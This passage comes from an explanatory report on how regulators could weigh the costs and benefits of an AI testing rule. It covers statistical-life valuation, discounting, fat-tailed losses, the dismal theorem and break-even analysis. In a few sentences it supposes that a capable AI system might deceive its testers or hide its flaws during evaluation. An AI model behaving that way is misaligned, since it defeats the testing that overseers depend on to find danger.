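Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he summarised the result as at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The example rule costs $2 billion, less than a hundredth of that. If Jones is even roughly right, the rule is easily affordable, and the dispute should be about whether testing removes any risk.

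Jones's model can't settle that, because the effectiveness of spending is one of its assumptions. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum post about the paper, objected that everything depends on how much risk a dollar removes. The commenter noted that people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and worried about what $100 billion a year would do. More spending always lowers the risk in Jones's model, so it can't represent the possibility that spending adds to the danger.

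### Counting what AI would give

Jones takes the arrival of AI as given, so society keeps all of AI's benefits however much it spends on safety, but a testing rule may delay those benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh the benefits against the danger. In their model, a planner acting for all of humanity must decide whether to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. When the planner can't eliminate the risk of extinction, the best choice is often not to develop it. They find the opposite only if extra wealth can raise people's wellbeing without limit.

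That finding is less decisive if AI also saves lives. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, because lives are then on both sides of the comparison. The same applies to the example rule. About 3 million people die in the United States each year. If new AI systems would prevent 1% of those deaths, a month's delay would result in 2,500 more deaths. The rule saves only 250 expected lives a year, even in the more favourable of the two cases worked out earlier. An analyst who values lives highly must therefore also count the deaths the delay would cause.

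Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the services that customers lose when a developer moves computing power to safety research. In the main scenario, AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, equal to about two months of use. In return, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Gan bases these probabilities on judgements about risk and doesn't present them as estimates, but the method shows how much customers give up for safety, which Jones's method does not.

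### Multiplying the value of a statistical life

All of these monetary estimates depend on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from very small risks and which may not apply to large ones. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, gives this as a reason to think that $1 trillion overstates the value of preventing 100,000 deaths. But *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* argues that people would pay much more than the standard value to avoid certain or highly probable death.

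A small model shows how both can be right. Suppose a person has lifetime resources W of $2.6 million and a value of statistical life V of $13 million, and has the same aversion to risk as in Jones's model. The most this person would pay to eliminate a risk of death q is

Vq / (1 + Vq/W)

The model also gives the compensation that the person would demand to accept the same risk:

| Risk of death | V × risk | Would pay to eliminate it | Would demand to accept it |
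|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $124,000 | $138,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million | $867,000 | $3.25 million |
| 1 in 5 | $2.6 million | $1.3 million | No sum is enough |

For large risks, simple multiplication overstates what people would pay to avoid the risk, since they can't pay more than they have. It understates what they would demand to accept it, and this amount may be the fairer measure when developers impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Multiplication also understates what people already in great danger would pay. In the same model, someone with a 99% chance of dying would pay about $1.9 million to lower it to 98%, 14 times what multiplication gives.

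The accuracy of the usual multiplication depends on each person's risk rather than the number of deaths. Even if the accident in the example rule were certain, it would kill only about one American in 6,600, and at that level of risk multiplication is accurate to within a tenth of a percent. A 1% chance of extinction is a 1% risk to each person, so the error is about 5%. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* is right that multiplication is inaccurate for large changes in risk, but a low-probability catastrophe is usually not a large change for any one person.

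The more serious problem is that the sum leaves out some losses. People who put a price on their own risk at work assume that their family, their country and the economy will survive them. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, count economic losses as well as deaths, and find that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of a year's consumption. Livermore points out that adding up the value of everyone alive also leaves out the loss of all future lives. The usual multiplication is therefore more likely to understate the loss from extinction than to overstate it.

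### Distant losses

A high discount rate can hide that omission, because it makes future lives count for almost nothing anyway. At a 7% rate, the 181,500 lives in Shulman and Thornley's argument are worth $646 billion today if the benefit comes in ten years. If the benefit comes in 50 years, they are worth $43 billion, and the $400 billion package fails the cost-benefit test. At a 2% rate, the same lives in 50 years are worth $472 billion, and the package passes.

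The estimated loss also depends on the time horizon. If a catastrophe destroyed the same amount of value every year forever, losses after the first century would make up 0.1% of the discounted total at a 7% rate and 14% at a 2% rate. At a zero rate, the total would grow with every year included, so the choice of horizon would determine the estimate. Officials may also shorten the horizon for convenience. The British assessment of 2023 covered ten years, so preventing a disaster in the eleventh would have added nothing to the estimated benefit.

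Some philosophers respond by giving future people full weight. Shulman and Thornley object that this "overshoots", because governments would then have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept it. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. This approach respects voters' wishes, but it makes the value of the future depend on how much people today care about it.

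### Losses without a typical size

The example rule assumes an accident of one size, but real accidents range from minor to ruinous. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, if the smallest loss is $1 billion, the chance that an accident costs more than x billion dollars is 1/x^a. The larger the exponent a, the rarer large losses are. The average loss is a/(a − 1) billion dollars if a is above 1.

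| Exponent | Average loss | Chance of a loss above $1 trillion | Share of the average due to such losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | Effectively all |

Past accidents would hardly help an analyst choose between these exponents. The median loss is $1.6 billion with an exponent of 1.5 and $1.9 billion with 1.1. Among 20 accidents, the expected number with losses above $10 billion is about 0.6 with the higher exponent and 1.6 with the lower. A record with one such accident is therefore consistent with either exponent, even though the average loss is almost four times as large with the lower one.

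The average loss at an exponent of 1 is no longer infinite if losses have an upper limit, as they do if the worst possible loss is the whole planet. But the analyst must then choose the limit, and the average depends on that choice. If every loss above $1 trillion counts as exactly $1 trillion, the average is $7.9 billion. With a limit of $1,000 trillion, it is $14.8 billion.

A rule may not prevent the worst accidents, so a fat tail isn't enough to justify it. Suppose the exponent is 1.1 and testing stops half of the accidents below $1 trillion but none of the larger ones, perhaps because only a system capable enough to deceive its testers could cause them. The rule then prevents an average of $2.7 billion of harm per accident, compared with $5.5 billion if testing stopped half of all accidents.

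### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails can undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. He asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in an uncertain future. If future growth follows a bell curve of known width, the answer is finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and the estimate may be wrong. Once the analyst allows for that error, the bell curve becomes a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails.

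An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In Weitzman's model, this value rises exponentially as outcomes get worse, while the probability of those outcomes falls only as a power law. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore infinite. More evidence makes the tails of the probability distribution thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin enough for the expected value to be finite.

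Weitzman didn't think society should pay an infinite price, so he put a floor under consumption. He linked the floor to a number that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. If that number is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. Under the dismal theorem, the amount worth paying rises without limit as the number rises. An analyst can always remove the infinity by choosing a floor or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on that choice.

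Weitzman named "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, which he thought the most serious. In a later restatement, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular theorem. Devanney, in *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong*, reads Weitzman's warnings about false accuracy as a polite way of calling cost-benefit results useless. That reading is too strong, since Weitzman also warned against being so "overawed" by the theorem as to abandon the method.

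Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the harm from falling consumption has no limit and either the tails are very fat or people are very averse to risk. He found that the tails of past collapses in consumption were not fat enough for it to hold. He also noted that the theorem does not include policy. If no policy can stop the largest asteroids, for example, their damage, however large, is irrelevant to the choice between policies.

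Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, judged some of these replies better than others. Several economists had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean that society should save everything, because the value of the next unit becomes finite once society has saved enough to rule out near-starvation. Millner objected that this argument holds only if people can move consumption into the future with certainty, which a catastrophe may prevent. He then extended the theorem to choices between policies. Under one common assumption about climate damage, the expected loss is infinite if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1.5. If damage is assumed to rise more steeply, the threshold falls to about 1.15. OMB's 2023 value of 1.4 lies between these two thresholds.

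Millner accepted the objection to assuming unlimited harm. If the harm from the worst outcome is finite, however large, expected losses are finite even with fat tails. Society must then decide how bad the worst outcome is, which is partly an ethical question. Asking individuals may not settle it. Millner showed that a society's total valuation can be unlimited even when each member's is limited, and that a tiny minority who fear catastrophe most can dominate the total.

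### Tiny probabilities that could justify anything

If there is no limit on how large a loss can be, a person can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. In Nordhaus's example, the assumptions behind the dismal theorem imply that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact is one divided by a number with a million zeros. A lobbyist could use the same reasoning to demand almost any AI rule, and an opponent could use it to reject the rule by imagining that the AI system it delays would have prevented human extinction.

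The simplest defence is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Weitzman objected that a probability should not be set to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. The result of applying a threshold also depends on how the analyst divides up the danger. If an AI system could cause a disaster in a thousand separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, the total probability would be about 1 in 1,000, but an official who compared each one with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore them all.

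Weitzman preferred to look at the reasons behind a probability. He worried less about genetically modified crops than about the climate, because countless mutations have already arisen in nature and wild plants have outcompeted nearly all of them. He also worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. He could find no mechanism that limits climate damage and no long record of similar events. By the same reasoning, an AI accident that researchers can describe step by step, and have partly reproduced in experiments, would get more weight than one that merely can't be ruled out.

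The arguments of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley are less open to this worry than the dismal theorem, because they count only losses to people alive today or soon after and start from risks of around 1%. Their weak point is how much spending reduces the risk. The reduction could be very small, or spending could even increase the risk.

### Choosing without probabilities

Two decision rules avoid the problem because they do not use probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret is based on how far each option falls short of the one that would have been best in hindsight. This shortfall is called regret, and the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

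In the example rule, suppose that the year will bring either no accident or one that testing would stop. The outcomes, in billions of dollars, are:

| | No accident | Accident that testing would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | −2 | −2 |
| Reject it | 0 | −1,000 |

Under maximin, the government should adopt the rule, since a loss of $2 billion is better than a loss of $1 trillion. Minimax regret gives the same result, because the government can regret at most $2 billion if it adopts the rule but may regret $998 billion if it rejects it. The probability of the accident doesn't affect either result. If it were one in a billion, the expected benefit would be at most $1,000 a year, and the government would still spend $2 billion under both methods.

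Even here, adding one possible outcome can reverse maximin's recommendation. If an accident that testing would miss could also happen that year, the worst outcome is −$1,002 billion with the rule and −$1,000 billion without it, so maximin favours rejection. Minimax regret still favours adoption, because the government would regret only the $2 billion it spent on tests that missed the accident.

Neither method gives a usable answer once the rule might forgo an equally large benefit. Suppose that a new AI system could stop a pandemic that would otherwise do $1 trillion of damage, but only if developers release it without delay. The table then becomes:

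| | No accident or pandemic | Accident that testing would stop | Pandemic that the system would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | −2 | −2 | −1,002 |
| Reject it | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The worst outcomes are now almost the same, and so are the largest regrets, at $1,002 billion for adoption and $998 billion for rejection. Both methods narrowly favour rejection, but would favour adoption if the imagined pandemic did $990 billion of damage instead. The choice depends on which invented disaster is slightly larger, regardless of which is more likely.

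Minimax regret is more useful when the decision-maker can list the possibilities and compare them on one scale. Gan uses it to choose a fixed rule for dividing a developer's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. Among the possibilities Gan tested, committing early to a constant rule loses little unless safety research also makes AI more capable. A regulator of unbuilt systems would first have to decide which disasters and lost benefits to list, which is hard without some view of how likely they are.

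## Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, officials calculate how large an unknown benefit would have to be to cover a rule's costs, and then judge whether the benefit is likely to be that large. Unlike maximin and minimax regret, the method takes probability into account, but officials only have to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even level, without estimating it exactly.

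In Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to use break-even analysis when effects that they cannot express in money are likely to be important. The agency calculates how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. It can also calculate how large an unquantified cost would have to be to cancel a known benefit. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) describes break-even analysis as standard practice in the US government when agencies can't quantify benefits. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein headed the White House office that reviews regulations.

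### The threshold

The expected yearly benefit of the example rule is p × e × L, where p is the yearly probability of the accident, e is the share of that risk that testing removes, and L is the loss. If C is the rule's yearly cost, the rule pays for itself when p × e × L is at least C. Dividing both sides by L gives:

p × e ≥ C / L

With a cost of $2 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, C / L is 0.002. To break even, testing must therefore lower the annual probability of the accident by at least 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. On average, a reduction of that size would save 100 lives and $700 million of property a year, which together are worth $2 billion.

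Many combinations of p and e meet this threshold:

| Yearly risk without the rule (p) | Share that testing must remove (e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 100% |

If the yearly risk is below 0.2%, the rule doesn't break even, even with perfect tests. An official can also start from e and solve for the yearly risk, p. If e is 30%, as in the earlier illustration, the rule breaks even when the yearly risk is at least 0.67%, or 1 in 150.

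An error in the cost estimate changes the threshold by the same proportion. If the month's delay considered earlier adds $17 billion to the cost, the threshold rises to 1.9 percentage points. If the yearly risk is 1%, no test could reduce it by that much.

### The size of the accident

Analysts can repeat the calculation for an accident of any size, but the answer changes enormously:

| Accident | Loss at $13 million a life | Yearly reduction needed |
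|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage | $1.65 billion | 1.2 accidents |
| 50,000 deaths and $350 billion of damage | $1 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| Death of all 340 million people in the United States | $4,420 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million |

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk at roughly the scale of the smallest accident. The example rule would have to prevent about six accidents of that size every five years to justify its cost if it had no other benefits. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, about what Ord's estimate of 10% a century implies, testing would justify its cost by removing only 1/2,200 of that risk.

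The tests and their cost are the same in every row, yet the highest threshold is 2.7 million times the lowest. An opponent of the rule can assume the small accident and a supporter can assume extinction without either making an arithmetic error. If testing prevented six 50-death accidents every five years, accident records from before and after the rule should show it. No record could confirm or refute a 1 in 2.2 million reduction in the chance of extinction, yet that is the case in which the rule breaks even most easily.

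A real testing rule would affect accidents of many sizes, so an analyst who considers only one size leaves out part of the benefit. Suppose that testing prevents 0.3 small accidents a year, lowers the probability of the trillion-dollar accident by 0.05 percentage points, and lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 4 million. Each effect alone is worth less than the rule's $2 billion cost, but together they are worth $2.1 billion, so the rule pays for itself. The omission matters most when losses have a fat tail, because an analyst who considers only a typical accident then ignores most of the expected loss.

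### Sunstein's case for the method

Sunstein thinks break-even analysis is most helpful when an agency knows a lower or upper bound for the benefit. The agency should adopt the rule if the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, and reject it if the highest plausible benefit is below the cost. An official who is confident that the yearly risk in the example is at least 1%, and that testing removes at least a quarter of it, can adopt the rule without knowing either figure exactly, because the risk would fall by at least 0.25 percentage points. An official who is sure that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 can reject the rule without knowing how much of that risk testing would remove.

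Bounds on the risk reduction don't show whether testing is worthwhile if the break-even threshold lies between them. The expert panel described earlier was split between estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for p. If testing halves the risk, the reduction is between 0.005 and 0.5 percentage points, a range that includes the threshold of 0.2.

When an agency has no bounds for an unpriced benefit, Sunstein suggests comparing that benefit with something that already has an official value. The value of a statistical life, about $9 million when he wrote, could serve as a ceiling for injuries and illnesses short of death. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000. Such benchmarks could help an analyst value injuries from an AI accident. They help much less with p and e, because agencies have no official list of probabilities for accidents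 involving unbuilt systems.

Sunstein shows how both techniques might work for a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the cameras to cost $546 million to $620 million and could put a price on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. It went ahead partly because the victims include very young children, sometimes killed by their own parents, and because cameras make parking easier. But it never calculated what those benefits would have to be worth to justify the rule. Sunstein takes the gap to be roughly $200 million. Doubling the value of a young child's life to $18 million adds $45 million, and valuing easier driving and parking at $30 a car adds $180 million. Together, these close the gap.

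Sunstein's draft multiplies the $30 by 60,000 cars, which gives only $1.8 million. It would take 6 million cars to reach $180 million. The $30 is also doubtful. Sunstein calls it a reasonable lower bound, but he notes that a camera would cost about $45 on many cars and that many buyers don't seem willing to pay that. He suggests they may not yet know how useful a camera is. The calculation still shows readers which number to question.

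Sunstein's main argument for using break-even analysis even without bounds or benchmarks is that it exposes the agency's assumptions. The agency can justify a rule conditionally, by stating what would have to be true for its benefits to cover its costs. For the example rule, it might say that testing is worthwhile if the yearly risk is at least 1% and the tests remove at least a fifth of it. Critics can challenge those assumptions, and the agency can revisit them later.

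Sunstein admits that a break-even analysis may be little more than a hunch. In his example of a rule to prevent a financial crisis, the rule costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and the crisis would cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. If the rule's cost is at the top of its range and the crisis's cost is at the bottom, the rule must lower the probability of a crisis by 1 in 30 to break even. If the reverse is true, 1 in 170,000 is enough. Sunstein hopes that regulators will very rarely have to pick an option arbitrarily, but this may be common with rules for AI systems that don't exist yet.

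### Farber's objections

Agencies use break-even analysis because they can't estimate a benefit reliably. In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that they can set reliable limits on it either. Ten accident-free years do set an upper limit on p, the 26% calculated earlier. But that limit could show that the example rule fails to break even only if it were below the break-even threshold, and it is 130 times the threshold.

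Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, worries most that officials will set the upper limit too low and so exclude the worst outcomes. Officials failed to anticipate before 2001 that terrorists might fly passenger jets into buildings, and they failed to anticipate that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Farber blames this partly on groups that discourage dissent and partly on experience, because an agency that has approved risky projects for years without a disaster may start to treat the risk as zero.

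An official who correctly judges that a rule's benefit will probably fall short of its cost can still be wrong to reject it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that testing lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it lowers it by 3 in 100. The reduction is very likely to be below the break-even threshold of 1 in 500, or 0.2 percentage points. But the average reduction is 0.31 percentage points, so the expected benefit is $3.1 billion a year, which exceeds the rule's cost.

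Farber also thinks that benchmarks mislead, because people may value the two things being compared for unrelated reasons. The $9 million value placed on a life reflects pay for risky work, whereas the value of clean water depends on such things as fisheries and tourism. Sunstein says it would be hard to defend valuing a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life, but Farber imagines ten sources that each discharge 12,000 gallons of a pollutant a day. If preventing each gallon is worth 25 cents, stopping the discharge is worth $11 million a year. An official who compares the AI threshold with familiar risks could make the same mistake. A yearly probability of 1 in 500 may seem high for a plane crash and low for a recession, but neither comparison is evidence about AI.

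Break-even analysis can also lead officials to compare a proposed rule only with having no rule. In 2012, the Department of Justice issued standards to prevent rape in prisons, at a cost of about $470 million a year. It calculated that the benefits would equal the cost if the standards reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. Because the standards passed this test so easily, several commenters asked for stricter ones, but the department refused for reasons that Farber considers dubious.

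The example rule could raise the same problem. Suppose it lowers the yearly risk by 0.3 percentage points for $2 billion, and a stricter version with outside inspection lowers it by 0.9 points for $5 billion. Both versions pass the break-even test, but the stricter one has a net benefit of $4 billion, compared with $1 billion for the basic one. Officials can learn this only by estimating how much each version reduces the risk, and break-even analysis appeals to them because it seems to spare them that work.

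In one of several alternatives Farber describes, an official takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected outcomes, with a weight that reflects how cautious to be. On the expert panel's lower estimate of p, the cost of testing plus the remaining expected loss is $2.05 billion a year with the rule, and the expected loss is $0.1 billion without it. On the higher estimate, the figures are $7 billion and $10 billion. The rule is therefore better if the higher estimate gets more than 39% of the weight. Farber values this approach because it makes the official's caution explicit. But finding the 39% threshold is also a break-even calculation, so the approach is closer to Sunstein's than Farber suggests.

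Nobody in this debate has shown which method leads to better decisions. Farber points out that Sunstein cites no experiments and no later checks on whether the benefits of such rules reached the threshold. Farber calls his own objections preliminary.

### Rules against terrorism

The Department of Homeland Security faced a similar problem after 2001, when it had to justify rules against rare and severe attacks. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) reports that security rules had largely escaped the usual cost-benefit requirements, partly because analysts poorly understood the probabilities and consequences. The department used break-even analysis instead. The paper criticises that analysis for relying on unstated assumptions and recommends moving towards an explicit comparison of costs and benefits.

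In one of Sunstein's examples, the Department of Homeland Security proposed controls in 2011 on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also serve as an explosive. The department based its break-even threshold on the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. It valued each life at $6 million and put the cost of the attack at $1.35 billion. The controls would cost $95.5 million a year, so they would break even if they prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. At $13 million a life, the attack would cost about $2.5 billion, and preventing one every 26 years would be enough.

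In 2013, the Coast Guard proposed electronic readers for transport workers' identity cards, at a cost of $26.5 million a year. It assumed that an average attack would cost about $3.5 billion and calculated that the readers had to prevent one every 130.9 years to break even.

These thresholds don't show whether either rule was worthwhile. If bombings like the one in Oklahoma City would otherwise happen every 20 years, the fertiliser controls could not pay for themselves on the department's figures even if they prevented every one. If they would otherwise happen every five years, the controls would need to prevent a little over a third of them to break even.

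LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, tried to provide the missing baseline. They analysed a proposal to require a passport or an approved card from people entering the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. The preferred version would cost about $360 million a year. They divided this by the expected yearly loss from all terrorism in the country, which gave the share of the risk that the proposal had to remove:

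e ≥ C / (p × L)

Here p × L is the sum of probability times loss over thousands of possible attacks. LaTourrette and Willis took this sum from a model that Risk Management Solutions built for insurers, using probabilities from experts. Their estimates ranged from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on how they valued casualties, so the document rule had to remove 7% to 13% of all terrorism risk in the country to break even. When they varied the threat level and the valuation method more widely, the break-even reduction ranged from 3.5% to 35%.

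This threshold is more useful than a number of years between attacks, because an official can consider whether checking documents at land borders could remove a tenth of all terrorism risk. It is still approximate. The insurers' model left out indirect economic losses and casualties other than workers, which made the threshold too high. The cost estimate may have left out lost trade with Canada and Mexico, which would have made the threshold too low.

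LaTourrette and Willis also calculated the threshold for a single type of attack, a nuclear explosion, using a cost of $425 million a year. The border checks were the same in each case, but the threshold varied with the assumed damage. If an explosion did $2 billion of damage, the lowest figure in the model, the document rule had to prevent one every five years to break even. At $42 billion, the average, it had to prevent one every 100 years, and at $625 billion, the highest, one every 1,400-odd years was enough.

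They note that calculations based on a single type of attack also leave out substitution, since terrorists may respond to a rule by choosing another weapon or target. Similarly, if an AI testing rule exempted small developers, risky work could move to them. The rule would then reduce total risk by less than one would estimate from the larger firms' test results.

Other critics think officials exaggerated the danger. *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier 2011) reproduces a summary of a paper by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who put the increase in domestic security spending over the decade after 2001 at more than $1 trillion. They accuse officials of concentrating on worst cases and of adding probabilities they should have multiplied. If an AI accident requires three independent failures, each with a 10% chance of happening, the probability of the accident is 1 in 1,000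 and the example rule fails. Adding the three probabilities would give 30%, and the rule would pass even if testing removed only a hundredth of the risk.

### Two unknowns in one threshold

The threshold applies only to the product of p and e, so a regulator can offset a lower estimate of one by raising the other. Suppose critics persuade the regulator to lower p from 1% to 0.5%. The example rule still passes if the regulator raises e from 20% to 40%, and nobody can disprove that figure before the tests exist. The regulator would be easier to hold to account if it had to state and justify its estimates of p and e separately.

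Officials can also go wrong by multiplying an average p by an average e, because the two may be related. A very capable AI system might be both more dangerous and better at hiding its flaws from testers. Suppose future systems are equally likely to be of two types. One has a yearly risk of 0.1%, and testing removes half of it. The other has a yearly risk of 1.9%, and testing removes only 5%. Multiplying the average risk of 1% by the average share removed, 27.5%, gives a reduction of 0.275 percentage points and a benefit of $2.75 billion. The true average reduction is 0.0725 points, worth $725 million, so the rule does not break even.

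Break-even analysis is more reliable when officials have evidence to compare the threshold with. In 2011, the Department of Transportation restricted truck and bus drivers' use of hand-held phones, at a cost of $12.1 million a year. At $6 million a life, the restriction had to prevent about two deaths a year to break even. The department could cite a study of the risks of reaching for and dialling a phone while driving, because crashes are frequent enough to study. An AI regulator has no comparable record for the example accident, so it has to compare the threshold with something else, such as experts' estimates of p.

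If officials don't compare a measure's benefits with its costs, they may treat any improvement as enough. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* gives the example of a single security guard at the entrance to one building, who makes people safer but may not improve safety enough to justify the guard's pay.

### Several rules and one disaster

Even if agencies analyse each rule correctly on its own, the rules together may cost more than they are worth. Suppose the yearly risk of the trillion-dollar accident is 1%, so the expected yearly loss is $10 billion. Five agencies each propose a rule that costs $2 billion and removes 30% of whatever risk remains. Each agency uses a baseline without the other four rules, finds a benefit of $3 billion and concludes its rule passes easily.

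The five agencies together claim $15 billion of benefits from preventing an accident with an expected loss of only $10 billion. If they adopt the rules one after another, the first prevents $3 billion of expected loss, the second $2.1 billion and the third less than $1.5 billion. Only the first two are worth their cost. All five cost $10 billion and prevent $8.3 billion of expected loss.

An agency can avoid this double counting by including the other rules in its baseline, but then the order matters, because the first agency has the easiest test to pass. Officials could instead assess the rules as a package. In Slate, critics of counterterrorism spending use break-even analysis to calculate how many attacks the overall increase in US homeland security spending since the 2001 attacks would have to prevent. This approach avoids counting the same attack as a benefit of several programmes, although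 a good total can still hide a useless programme.

Analyzing rules separately can also make useful ones look worthless. A duty to test may do little if developers can ignore the results, and a power to block dangerous releases may do little if nobody tests. If each rule costs $1 billion and prevents no harm alone, neither breaks even. Together they would cost $2 billion but might lower the yearly risk by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion.

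### Stating an estimate and updating it

In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner propose that agencies instead state their own estimates of uncertain benefits, even if the first ones are rough, and update them as evidence arrives. An agency that found both halves of the expert panel equally credible would estimate the yearly risk at about 0.5%, high enough for the rule to pass if testing halves that risk.

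The accident record would change this estimate very slowly. After ten years without an accident, the weight on the higher estimate of p would fall only from 50% to 47.5%. The weight would fall below 39%, the point at which the rule stops paying for itself, after about 43 accident-free years, assuming the systems stay the same.

Researchers could get evidence about e much sooner by planting flaws in AI systems and counting how many the tests find and developers then fix. If the results suggested that testing removes a third of the risk rather than half, the expected benefit would fall to $1.7 billion, which is less than the rule would cost. An agency that had published only the break-even threshold would have no estimate to revise.

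Stated estimates also make double counting easier to notice, because anyone can add up the reductions that different agencies claim. However, readers may trust a guess more once it appears in a table. Agencies that follow Masur and Posner's advice would need to publish the reasons for an estimate along with the number.

### Errors for and against regulation

Sunstein's examples all come from rules that agencies had proposed or issued, and agencies seldom publish an analysis that undermines their own proposal. His list therefore can't show how often break-even analysis stops a bad rule. A rule's supporters can usually get a low break-even threshold by assuming a very large loss, and then describe any reduction above it as plausible.

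Politics can add to this bias. The Cato Institute describes US decisions on counterterrorism as "exceptionally risk averse" and says that officials fear the reaction to relaxing security measures, even ones that aren't cost-effective. This seems to contradict Farber's view that officials dismiss unlikely disasters. Both can be right if officials give too much weight to recent disasters and too little to ones that have never happened. The accident in the example rule hasn't happened yet, so officials are probably more likely to underestimate it now and to overestimate it after a first case.

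Break-even analysis leads to too little regulation when officials require proof that a rule will meet its threshold, because nobody can provide that proof for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Sunstein considers a presumption that agencies should not act without such proof, and finds it arbitrary when the benefits could be very large. He points out that people buy insurance without knowing the odds and are not irrational to do so. But insurance buyers know the premium and what the policy will pay, while an AI regulator may know neither the full cost of a rule nor how much of the loss it will prevent.

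If the expert panel's range is right, wrongly rejecting the example rule could do more harm than wrongly adopting it. Adopting it when the true reduction is 0.005 percentage points loses $1.95 billion a year, while rejecting it when the true reduction is 0.5 points forgoes $3 billion a year. This favours adoption if the two cases are about equally likely, but the comparison depends on the $2 billion cost. If the rule also caused the month's delay, adopting it would lose $14 billion a year even on the panel's higher estimate.

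## Expert elicitation

The example rule's benefits equal its costs if testing lowers the yearly probability of the accident by 0.2 percentage points. Officials have no accident record from which to estimate whether testing would do that, but they can ask people who know the technology. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. The structure guards against common mistakes, such as deferring to the most senior person present or giving ranges that are too narrow.

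### The procedure

Organisers first choose the experts. For the example accident, they would want people who build AI systems, people who test them, and people who know how failures spread through power grids or hospitals. Many organisers also recruit superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, because knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good probability estimates.

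The organisers then write a question that someone can later settle, such as how likely it is that an AI system will cause an accident that kills at least 50,000 people during 2028, with a named panel to judge the cause. They must also tell the experts whether to assume that the rule exists. In a survey from May and June 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expect a rule to pass will give a lower risk than experts who assume it won't, and a cost-benefit analysis needs the estimate that assumes no rule.

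The next step is to train the experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give participants background data, simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting. Each expert then answers alone. To reduce overconfidence, the organisers ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the range contains the true value.

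Suppose an expert is 50% sure that the yearly risk, p, is between 0.2% and 1%, with a best guess of 0.5%. Organisers who want an 80% range from everyone can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives a range of 0.02% to 1.3%. If testing removes a fifth of the risk, the rule breaks even when p is 1%. The original range stops at that value, but the wider one includes higher values, at which the rule would pass.

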